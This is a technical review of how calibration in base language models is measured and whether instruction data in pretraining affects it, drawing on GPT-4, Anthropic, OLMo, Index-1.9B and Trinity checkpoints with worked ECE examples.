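# Does instruction and chat data in pretraining damage the calibration of base language models?

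## What does it mean for a base model to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, about 70 percent of the answers to which it assigns a 70 percent probability should be correct. Base models are the checkpoints that developers release after training a model to predict text and before turning it into an assistant. Early studies found that base models were calibrated and that later training on human preferences damaged their calibration. Many base models released today have already been trained on instruction data, which pairs requests with responses and includes chat dialogues. Whether this damages their calibration is an open question, and the answer may depend on how calibration is measured.

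### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often a hundred thousand entries or more. At each position it computes one score per entry (a logit), and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

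p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is the log loss, or cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.61 if it was 0.01. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log loss of a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. This penalty matters for calibration because the expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates this standard result for neural networks.

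### The definition

Guo and colleagues also give the definition that most later work takes over. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction, P̂ the probability it attaches to that prediction (its confidence), and Y the truth. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

For a language model, Y is the token that actually follows and Ŷ is the model's top guess. Checking only the top guess ignores the rest of the distribution, which text generation also draws from. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats every probability in every predicted distribution as a forecast. Next-token calibration in this full sense means that, of all the tokens given probability p across all positions, a fraction p are the actual next token. Most vocabulary entries occur too rarely to check this for each one separately. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30 percent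 of the vocabulary never occurred and another 41 percent occurred at most ten times, so *Full-ECE* pools the forecasts for all entries.

A model can meet this definition without being accurate. For example, a model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration and accuracy can also improve at different times during training. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked one model from the Pythia family (open models built for research) through pretraining. On ordinary text, its calibration error fell to a low level very early and stayed there, while its accuracy kept rising.

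A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions at that confidence that were correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For example, a model is overconfident if only 75 percent of the predictions it makes at 0.9 confidence are correct. The diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few.

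### Expected calibration error, worked by hand

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. One sorts the n predictions into bins of similar confidence B₁, B₂, and so on, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes ten top guesses about the next token, and we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three equal bins.

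| Bin | Confidence of the right guesses | Confidence of the wrong guesses | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25, underconfident |
| Middle | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| High | 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15, overconfident |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.11. An ECE of zero would mean that confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

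The ECE depends on how the guesses are binned. If all ten go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.61 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops to 0.01. The overconfidence at the top and the underconfidence at the bottom cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list this sensitivity among the metric's main weaknesses and complain that authors rarely justify their binning. They add that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy on the dataset as its confidence. In the example, a model that gave 0.6 for all ten guesses would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence would not show which guesses to trust.

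The Brier score closes that loophole. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

The ten guesses in the table have a Brier score of 0.22, which is better than the 0.24 from always stating 0.6. Like log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. But it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can lower its Brier score by learning more facts, without any change in how well its confidence fits its accuracy, so a comparison between two models needs both the Brier score and a separate measure of calibration.

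Smooth ECE removes the bins, so a prediction is no longer grouped differently because its confidence is 0.66 instead of 0.67. Around each confidence level, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence, giving nearby predictions the most weight. The weights follow a bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that predictions near the ends do not distort the average. The curve's width still affects the result, but according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the standard version requires the width to equal the resulting error, so the analyst does not choose it.

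### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to fix a miscalibrated model. It divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's top answer and accuracy stay the same. On one image classifier, this reduced the ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent.

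When temperature scaling works this well, the model's ranking of the options was sound and its probabilities were only too sharp or too flat overall. But it cannot fix every pattern of miscalibration. In the invented example, a T above 1 would correctly lower the high confidences, but it would also lower the low ones, which are already too low.

### Three properties under one name

Researchers apply the word "calibration" to at least three different measurements on language models.

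The broadest definition of calibration covers every token of ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues came close to measuring this. They drew 100,000 samples from the Pile, a large English corpus, picked a random position in each, and compared the model's top guess with the actual token. Pythia models of all eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had an ECE below 0.1. Liu and colleagues applied their whole-vocabulary measure to checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model Baichuan-2 and found that the error fell steadily during training.

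Answer-letter calibration is much narrower. The researcher shows the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) made the format popular, partly because each option is then a single token whose probability is easy to read. The result still depends on small choices, such as which options are scored. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) score all four options of each question, while many other studies score only the model's first choice. A model that always puts 0.9 on its first choice, splits the remainder evenly, and is right 70 percent of the time has a gap of 0.2 on its first choices. Each of the other options has a probability of 0.033 and is correct 10 percent of the time (if the right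 answers it misses are spread evenly), a gap of 0.067. The ECE over all four options is therefore 0.1, half the figure for first choices alone. Because of such differences, ECE values from different papers are rarely comparable, even on the same benchmark.

Semantic calibration concerns the meaning of free-form answers. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris" or "It's Paris", and no single token probability gives its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define that confidence through a function B that sorts answers into classes with the same meaning. The probability of a class k is the total probability of all the strings z that belong to it:

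π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with B(x, z) = k

The most probable class is the model's answer, and its probability is the semantic confidence. Because summing over all strings is impossible, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses per question at temperature 1, sort them into classes with text-matching rules or a second language model, and estimate each class's probability from its share of the responses. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7, with a sampling error of about six percentage points. They then use smooth ECE to compare these confidences with the share of correct answers over many questions.

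None of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose one token in ten thousand of a test corpus is the answer letter of an exam question. If a model's confidence on those letters exceeded its accuracy by 0.3, the ECE over the corpus would change by at most 0.00003, too small a change for a test on ordinary text to reveal the fault. A good score on answer letters is also only weak evidence of good calibration on the other tokens.

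Almost all published calibration figures concern answer letters or sampled answers. Claims that base models have next-token calibration usually rest on a narrow set of tokens, and the terminology obscures this. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), for example, reports results on multiple-choice labels under the heading "Token-Level Calibration". Developers publish little calibration data themselves. The GPT-4 technical report of 2023 documented calibration before and after preference training, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the documentation of nine recent model releases, including Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.

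Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's average uncertainty per token while it generates text (its entropy) with its log loss on human text. The two would be equal in a model that matched human text. In the base models they tested, entropy rose above log loss as the generated text got longer, because each slightly odd token becomes context for the next. A model can therefore have sound probabilities on human-written text and still drift when it generates its own. Entropy calibration, the match between entropy and log loss, is a separate property, and this report always refers to it by its full name.

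### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages that differ in what they optimise. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the later stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's data and code. Their settings show the usual order of the stages.

| Stage | Training data for OLMo 2 1B | What the training optimises |
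|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 trillion tokens of text | Log loss |
| Mid-training | 50 billion tokens from a selected mixture | Log loss, with the step size falling to zero |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 861,812 example conversations | Log loss on the assistant's tokens only |
| Preference training | 371,767 pairs of a better and a worse response | A higher probability for the better response relative to the worse |
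| Reinforcement learning | 29,689 prompts, then 7,499 mathematics prompts | A reward from an automatic checker |

Everything after mid-training is post-training. The preference method in this recipe is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for the kinds of responses people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues place the division that matters for calibration between SFT and the stages after it. Pretraining, mid-training and SFT all use log loss to fit the frequencies of some body of text. DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning with a checker do not, and a model can do well under them by concentrating probability on one favoured answer.

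A base model is a checkpoint from before post-training, whatever its corpus contained. That corpus may well include conversations. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* a base model built from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and a further stage for long documents. They included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mixture to prepare the model for post-training.

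Mid-training on instruction and chat data normally differs from SFT in that the loss covers every token, including the user's request. But the mid-training recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) applies the loss only to the assistant's turns, because also training on the output of software tools lowered the final model's score on a programming benchmark by about ten points. A base model from that recipe has already been trained with the same objective as SFT.

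## What did the first comparisons of pretrained and RLHF-trained models find?

The claim that pretraining produces calibrated models and that RLHF damages their calibration comes mainly from two company reports, one by Anthropic in 2022 and one by OpenAI in 2023. Each company tested models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training and found the pretrained models better calibrated.

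### Anthropic's pretrained models

Earlier researchers had usually found that a language model's probabilities on question answering needed adjusting before they matched its accuracy. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that how well the two match depends heavily on how the question is asked. They tested four pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests. They also used several other benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

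When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which has no letters and requires the model to write out the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect a model to be calibrated if the prompt did not list the options first, because the model would have to divide its probability among many wordings of the same answer.

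Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and further when the prompt contained five solved examples. Accuracy also rose with size, but the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks.

When the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and calibration on that option became much worse. Including twenty examples in the prompt did not help.

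Kadavath and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. After the model answers an open question, a second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). On proposed answers taken from existing multiple-choice tasks, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. On its own answers, without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50 percent, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than separation.

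So a pretrained model's probabilities could help predict its errors and still be poorly calibrated, and a better prompt could correct the calibration. Instruction data in pretraining might partly replace the examples in such a prompt by making the question-and-answer format familiar. If so, it would improve calibration, at least on prompts without examples. The Anthropic experiments did not test this.

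### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the figure that later papers cite as evidence of a difference in calibration between pretrained and RLHF-trained models. Its two reliability diagrams show the pretrained and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU, pooling the probabilities of all four answer letters. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one, about ten times as high.

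Kadavath and colleagues computed their ECE from only first choices, so the two reports' values are not comparable. OpenAI did not state the number of questions in the subset, how it prompted either model, or the sampling error of either value. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference unless the subset was very small.

RLHF does not seem to have reduced the model's knowledge. OpenAI reports that the base model averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0 percent. Scores on individual exams changed much more. For example, the score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7 to 63.3 percent, and the score on a microeconomics exam fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent. These exams had only 60 and 30 questions, respectively, so chance may account for much of the change.

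The figure shows the effect of post-training as a whole. OpenAI mentions both supervised fine-tuning data and RLHF in its account of the safety training, and a comparison of only two checkpoints can't show which of them hurt calibration. Later authors have drawn more specific conclusions than the figure supports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints the figure and suggests that post-trained models lose calibration because reinforcement learning optimizes something other than log loss. That explanation may well be right, but testing it requires experiments on supervised fine-tuning alone.

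### Sharper probabilities or lost knowledge?

A model can become overconfident in two ways. Its probabilities may all become too extreme but still differ between hard and easy questions, or they may no longer reflect that difference. Temperature scaling helps to distinguish the two cases.

Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of an assistant that they had trained with RLHF from their own pretrained models. Its calibration looked very poor at first, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. They described the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

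A hypothetical example shows how a single temperature can restore calibration. Suppose a pretrained model gives four options the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and its first choice is right on 60 percent of such questions. If post-training multiplies all its logits by 2.5, the probabilities become about 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. The model is now overconfident, but dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. If post-training scales the logits by the same factor on every question, the model loses no information about its uncertainty.

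If post-training had erased this information, so that the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.92 on every question and split the rest evenly, the temperature needed to match its average confidence to its accuracy would depend on the test. It would be about 2.4 on a test where the model scored 60 percent and about 1.4 on one where it scored 80 percent. A single temperature of 2.5 worked on three evaluations, which is therefore evidence for uniform sharpening, provided that the model's accuracy differed between them. Earlier work at Anthropic on gender bias fits this reading, since its RLHF models had bias scores very similar to those of an ordinary language model at a lower temperature.

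Later tests found that adjusting the temperature repaired calibration less completely. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five RLHF-trained assistants on open-ended questions from three datasets. They estimated each model's semantic confidence from ten sampled answers per question, then fitted a temperature to these confidences. The table gives the ECE before and after this fitting.

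| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.451 → 0.317 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.079 | 0.216 → 0.149 | 0.432 → 0.304 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.409 → 0.368 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 |

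The temperature never removed as much as a third of the error. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the method. When all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 1, and no temperature applied afterwards can lower it. For the two Claude models, the researchers also kept a default sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens, which makes the samples agree more often. This experiment also measured semantic calibration, while the Anthropic experiment measured answer-letter calibration. A single temperature may correct answer-letter calibration but not semantic calibration.

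A simpler reason to doubt that sharpening fully explains the effect of post-training is that temperature never changes a model's first choice, while post-training sometimes does. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted a post-trained model's temperature to the confidence of its pretrained version. On questions where the two models chose different answers, the pretrained model's confidence was lower than the post-trained model's accuracy. Including those questions pushed the temperature too high and left the post-trained model underconfident, so their method uses only the questions on which both models agree.

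Uniform sharpening therefore seems to be a good first approximation for answer letters in the one case Kadavath and colleagues tested, and a poorer one for free-form answers. If instruction data raised a base model's ECE, fitting a temperature could likewise help show whether the data had only sharpened the model's probabilities, which is easy to undo, or had removed information about its uncertainty.

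### How pure were the pretrained models?

The pretrained GPT-4 model in these comparisons had seen some benchmark data as well as ordinary text. OpenAI said that it trained the model on publicly available and licensed data, and declined to describe how it built the dataset. But it reported in an appendix that it had mixed examples from the training sets of MATH and GSM-8K, two math benchmarks, into pretraining to improve mathematical reasoning. These examples were a tiny fraction of the training data. While checking for contamination, OpenAI also found that it had accidentally included portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, in the training set.

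GSM-8K pairs each word problem with a written solution, so it is instruction data in the broad sense of a question followed by a response, though it is not chat data. GPT-4's pretraining mixture therefore contained at least a little instruction data, and the pretrained model still reached an ECE of 0.007. This shows that including some instruction data need not ruin answer-letter calibration. It is weak evidence about larger amounts, and there is no version of GPT-4 without the mathematics examples to compare it with.

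Memorised test questions could also make a pretrained model seem better calibrated than it is. OpenAI checked a random sample of MMLU questions and estimated that about 0.6 percent of the test appeared in the pretraining data, too little to explain the good calibration. However, OpenAI searched for matching strings of text, so the check would miss reworded questions. It was also not designed to count exam questions from other sources in the same lettered format.

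Less is known about the corpus behind the Anthropic models, though about 10 percent of it was code. An earlier paper from the company, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes a corpus with the same share of code. Most of its natural language came from filtered web pages (55 percent) and internet books (32 percent). The smaller sources included the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, chat logs from the Ubuntu software community, and film scripts. The 2022 models probably used a similar mixture, in which case their pretraining data also included many answered questions and conversations, though people had written these for one another rather than to demonstrate how an assistant should respond to requests.

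The first comparisons were therefore between stages of training. The pretrained and post-trained models differed in both training objective and data, and neither company measured how a pretrained model's calibration changes with the make-up of its corpus. Kadavath and colleagues came closest by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, one pretrained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset and the other on a single copy mixed with lower-quality web text. But they used the pair to study whether models can learn to predict which questions they will answer correctly, and did not report either model's calibration on multiple-choice questions.

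## How much instruction data do base models see, and which have a clean counterpart?

In the two best-documented families of open base models, instruction data makes up less than one percent of all training tokens. Almost all of it is added in mid-training, where it makes up 13 to 28 percent of the mixture. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data at all. According to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's announcement of its own open models, most "base" releases contain some instruction data.

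A researcher who knows the share of instruction data in pretraining still needs a counterpart to measure that data's effect on calibration. The counterpart is a second checkpoint from the same training run that differs only in never having seen the instruction data. A few model pairs come close to this.

### What the Allen Institute discloses

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the fullest accounts of its pretraining data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of at least 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95 percent of them from the web. Mid-training then uses samples of 50, 100 or 300 billion tokens from a selected mixture. The mixture's main instruction source is FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as requests and answers, and a smaller source is questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

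Ettinger and colleagues used more kinds of instruction data for Olmo 3. The table groups the sources that both teams list for mid-training.

| Share of mid-training tokens | OLMo 2, 50 billion | OLMo 2, 100 billion | OLMo 2, 300 billion | Olmo 3, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction collections | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions and answers | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Written-out reasoning | none listed | none listed | none listed | 8.3% |
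| Mathematics | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% | 19.2% |

The first three rows add up to 19 percent of the smallest OLMo 2 mixture and 28 percent of the Olmo 3 mixture. Much of the mathematics also consists of problems followed by solutions, so a broad definition of instruction data would give higher figures. The first three rows make up about a quarter of one percent of pretraining and mid-training combined for OLMo 2 7B, and about half a percent for Olmo 3.

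Even such small amounts can change a model a great deal when they come at the end of training. Walsh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished its first stage of training and trained it on just 576 million more tokens, about a third of them mathematical. Its score on 200 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, rose from 28.5 to 63.5 percent. The added data included GSM8K's own training questions, which favoured a large gain.

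Ettinger and colleagues give two reasons for keeping questions, answers and chats out of the first stage. There is too little of this material to matter among trillions of tokens, and it affects benchmark scores so strongly that it would obscure the value of other sources.

Their first stage is still weighted towards text that resembles an assistant's answers. They trained a classifier to select web pages, using examples of good text from instruction collections, chatbot conversations, and a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They favoured high-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A base model can therefore learn some of an assistant's style from ordinary web pages before it is trained on any instruction data.

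### The form of the data

The share of tokens that are instruction data is a poor guide to what a model learned from them. Three features of the data are relevant to calibration: whether it contains multiple-choice questions, whether it uses a chat template (the special tokens and role labels that mark the turns of a conversation), and whether the loss covers the request as well as the response.

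Olmo 3's mid-training mixture included 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, in about 101 million short documents. Ettinger and colleagues took these from a pool of 21.6 billion tokens, which they made by having a language model rewrite Reddit posts and comments as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Answer-letter calibration is about the probabilities a model gives on this kind of question. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, half from this source and half from the web, the model scored 3 points higher on MMLU than after a run on web text alone. The trial measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence rose by the same amount.

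Olmo 3 saw less of the chat template. Ettinger and colleagues took conversations from Tülu 3, a collection made for supervised fine-tuning, removed the special tokens, and separated the messages with double line breaks. They chose this format after trial runs with both versions. The base model learned from these conversations what users and assistants write, but not the markers that a chat program puts around each turn. A calibration test that wraps its questions in a chat template would use a format that the model did not learn from these conversations.

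Without the markers, the loss presumably covers the user's words too, as is usual in mid-training. The same seems true of Bilibili's Index-1.9B, since supervised fine-tuning is the only stage where Li and colleagues mention restricting the loss to the response.

### All instructions, or no model-written text

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) trained models only on instruction data in *FineInstructions*. They turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. They started from about 18 million templates based on real users' queries, matched each document with templates it could answer, and filled in the blanks. At least 80 percent of each answer had to come directly from the document. They then had a small language model grade the pairs and kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5.

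Two 1.8-billion-parameter models were trained on about 300 billion tokens each, one on instruction pairs and the other on the original documents. On MixEval, a set of questions drawn from other benchmarks, the model trained on instruction pairs scored 33.0 percent and the other scored 24.0 percent.

The two models differ in the quality of their training text as well as its form, because the conversion also removed page headers, menus and weaker passages, and the grading step removed more. They are not a cleanly matched pair, though they appear to have the largest possible difference in instruction data. Patel and colleagues have released their trained models.

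The instruction-trained model would also be hard to test on answer letters. Patel and colleagues report that it consistently writes long answers and gives low probability to short ones, including the options of a multiple-choice question. Its probability for the letter B would partly reflect this bias against short answers. Rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to add up to one would remove some of the bias, but the remaining differences might still be a poor measure of the model's knowledge. Sampling full answers and measuring semantic calibration would suit it better. Patel and colleagues did not report log loss on ordinary text, where they concede that standard pretraining probably does better.

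Microsoft AI took nearly the opposite approach with the base model described in its June 2026 report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. It trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, with no synthetic data from language models. The developers also tried to remove AI-generated text from the collected data, and they excluded open training datasets and the site Hugging Face, where many instruction collections are stored. Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus, with more weight on code, science and mathematics, so mid-training can be done without chatbot transcripts or synthetic answers.

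This policy excludes text based on who wrote it, regardless of its form, so forum threads in which one person answers another, or textbook exercises with solutions, would pass. The Microsoft model probably saw a fair amount of instruction data in the broad sense, all of it written by people.

During development, Microsoft AI judged its base models mainly by log loss on nearly 40 held-out collections, some of which contain conversations between people and AI systems. Log loss reflects both calibration and knowledge, so these scores don't show how well calibrated the model is. The report also doesn't describe a second version trained with synthetic instructions, so the model has no counterpart to compare it with.

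### Index-1.9B: three checkpoints from one recipe

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. Li and colleagues trained Index-1.9B, a model with 1.9 billion parameters (not counting its embeddings), on 2.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. They held the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lowered it to one percent of its peak over the last 400 billion tokens. They released three base checkpoints:

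- The constant-learning-rate checkpoint comes from just before the decay.
- Index-1.9B-Pure went through the decay on natural text, with instruction data filtered out.
- Index-1.9B-Base went through the decay on a mixture that included instruction data.

The set is useful because learning-rate decay and instruction data are usually introduced together. Pure and Base both went through the decay, and Li and colleagues state that they differ only in the instruction data. Comparing Pure with the constant-rate checkpoint does not isolate the effect of the lower learning rate, because Pure was also trained on 400 billion more tokens and on better text, with a larger share of books, encyclopedias and academic papers.

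Pure averaged 50.61 on six benchmarks, and Base averaged 64.92. Li and colleagues do not give the share of instruction data in Base, but they do give it for a separate ablation (an experiment that changes one component). From a single checkpoint in the constant-rate phase, they ran two decays of 50,000 steps each, one on natural text and the other on the same mixture plus 7 percent instruction data. At the main run's batch size, each decay would have processed about 200 billion tokens, including some 14 billion tokens of instruction data in the second.

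| Benchmark | Pure | Base | Ablation, natural text | Ablation, 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.24 | 52.53 | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 46.53 | 57.01 | 43.61 | 52.41 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 45.19 | 52.79 | 42.35 | 49.79 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 41.97 | 65.15 | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 61.10 | 81.35 | 61.61 | 78.86 |
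| HellaSwag (choosing the likely ending of a passage) | 62.63 | 80.69 | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| Average of the six | 50.61 | 64.92 | 49.55 | 58.27 |

In the ablation, the instruction data raised MMLU by about 7 points and the two science tests by about 17. The score on GSM8K more than doubled, from 12.81 to 28.89. Both branches started from the same checkpoint, so the comparison is good evidence that the instruction data caused most of the gains, although Li and colleagues ran each branch only once.

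HellaSwag does not fit the pattern. Base scored 18 points higher than Pure on it, but in the ablation the instruction data lowered the score by more than 5 points. Base's score of 80.69 was also close to the 81.3 listed for Mistral 7B, a model several times its size. Li and colleagues do not explain either result.

One possible explanation is that the instruction data in Base included questions much like HellaSwag's, and the 7 percent mixture did not. (Exposure to benchmark questions can also affect calibration, so it needs to be treated separately as a rival cause.) Scoring is another possible explanation. For HellaSwag and the two science tests, Li and colleagues calculated accuracy both by comparing the probabilities of the written-out options and by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, then reported the higher score. A model that has just learned to answer with letters could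 score much higher on the second method with no added knowledge. The reported scores for Pure and Base may therefore come from different methods.

The scoring rule cannot easily explain the fall in the ablation. If the rule applied there too, the model with instruction data scored no more than 57.80 under either method, while the model without it scored 63.21 under at least one. HellaSwag's endings read like ordinary prose, so the instruction data may have made the model somewhat worse at continuing such text. One benchmark in one pair of runs is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason to measure next-token calibration on ordinary text as well as on exam questions.

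Each of the two Index pairs has a weakness for studying calibration. The ablation pair has a known amount of instruction data and a shared starting point, but its checkpoints are not the ones Bilibili released. Anyone can download Pure and Base, but the size of the difference in their instruction data is unknown. Pure's pretraining data also includes some conversation. Li and colleagues attribute the chat version's lively manner to the large amount of forum text in pretraining, and they do not describe how they separated instruction data from natural text.

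### A smaller effect in OLMo 2

A similar comparison at the Allen Institute gave a much smaller result. While choosing the OLMo 2 mixture, Walsh and colleagues trained several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from one checkpoint, each on 50 billion tokens as the learning rate fell to zero. Two of the mixtures contained the same web pages, reference works and mathematics, but one also took about 7 percent of its tokens from FLAN and Stack Exchange, with the other sources reduced almost exactly in proportion.

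| Test | Without instruction data | With about 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tasks (average) | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Tasks with written answers (average) | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| MMLU | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K (200 questions) | 52.0 | 46.5 |

MMLU rose by less than one point, compared with more than seven in the Index ablation. The drop on GSM8K was 11 questions out of 200, which could easily be chance.

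Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. At 50 billion tokens, the OLMo 2 run contained only about 3.6 billion tokens of instruction data, roughly a quarter of the amount in the Index ablation. Walsh and colleagues also removed FLAN documents that overlapped with their test questions, while Li and colleagues do not mention doing so.

The models also had different starting points. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint already scored 59.8 on MMLU before the learning rate fell, so it could evidently handle multiple-choice questions, and it scored only 63.7 after mid-training. Smaller models often can't handle such questions before mid-training. OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9 after its first stage, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and 44.3 after mid-training. Mid-training includes much besides instruction data, but the pattern suggests that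 small models learn the multiple-choice format late and improve most from training on it. Index-1.9B is also small, but even its Pure version scored well above guessing.

The effect on calibration may therefore also depend on model size. Instruction data could change both a small model's accuracy and the probability it assigns to its chosen letter, while the same share of such data might change very little in a larger model that can already use the format. A result from Index-1.9B alone would be a poor guide to a model hundreds of times larger.

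### Trinity Large: two checkpoints that differ in many ways

At that larger scale, Arcee AI has released two checkpoints of Trinity Large, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. According to the *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* model card, that checkpoint comes from 10 trillion tokens into pretraining, before any learning-rate decay, and has seen no instruction data. The *Trinity-Large-Base* card describes the finished base model, after 17 trillion tokens.

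The pair invites the comparison that interests students of calibration, but the two checkpoints differ in at least five ways besides instruction data. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe what happened between them:

- Training continued for another 7 trillion tokens.
- The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak.
- The mixture shifted from general web text towards mathematics, code and science.
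- In the last phase, the developers changed how they combined documents into training batches.
- A further stage on long documents extended the length of text the model can handle.

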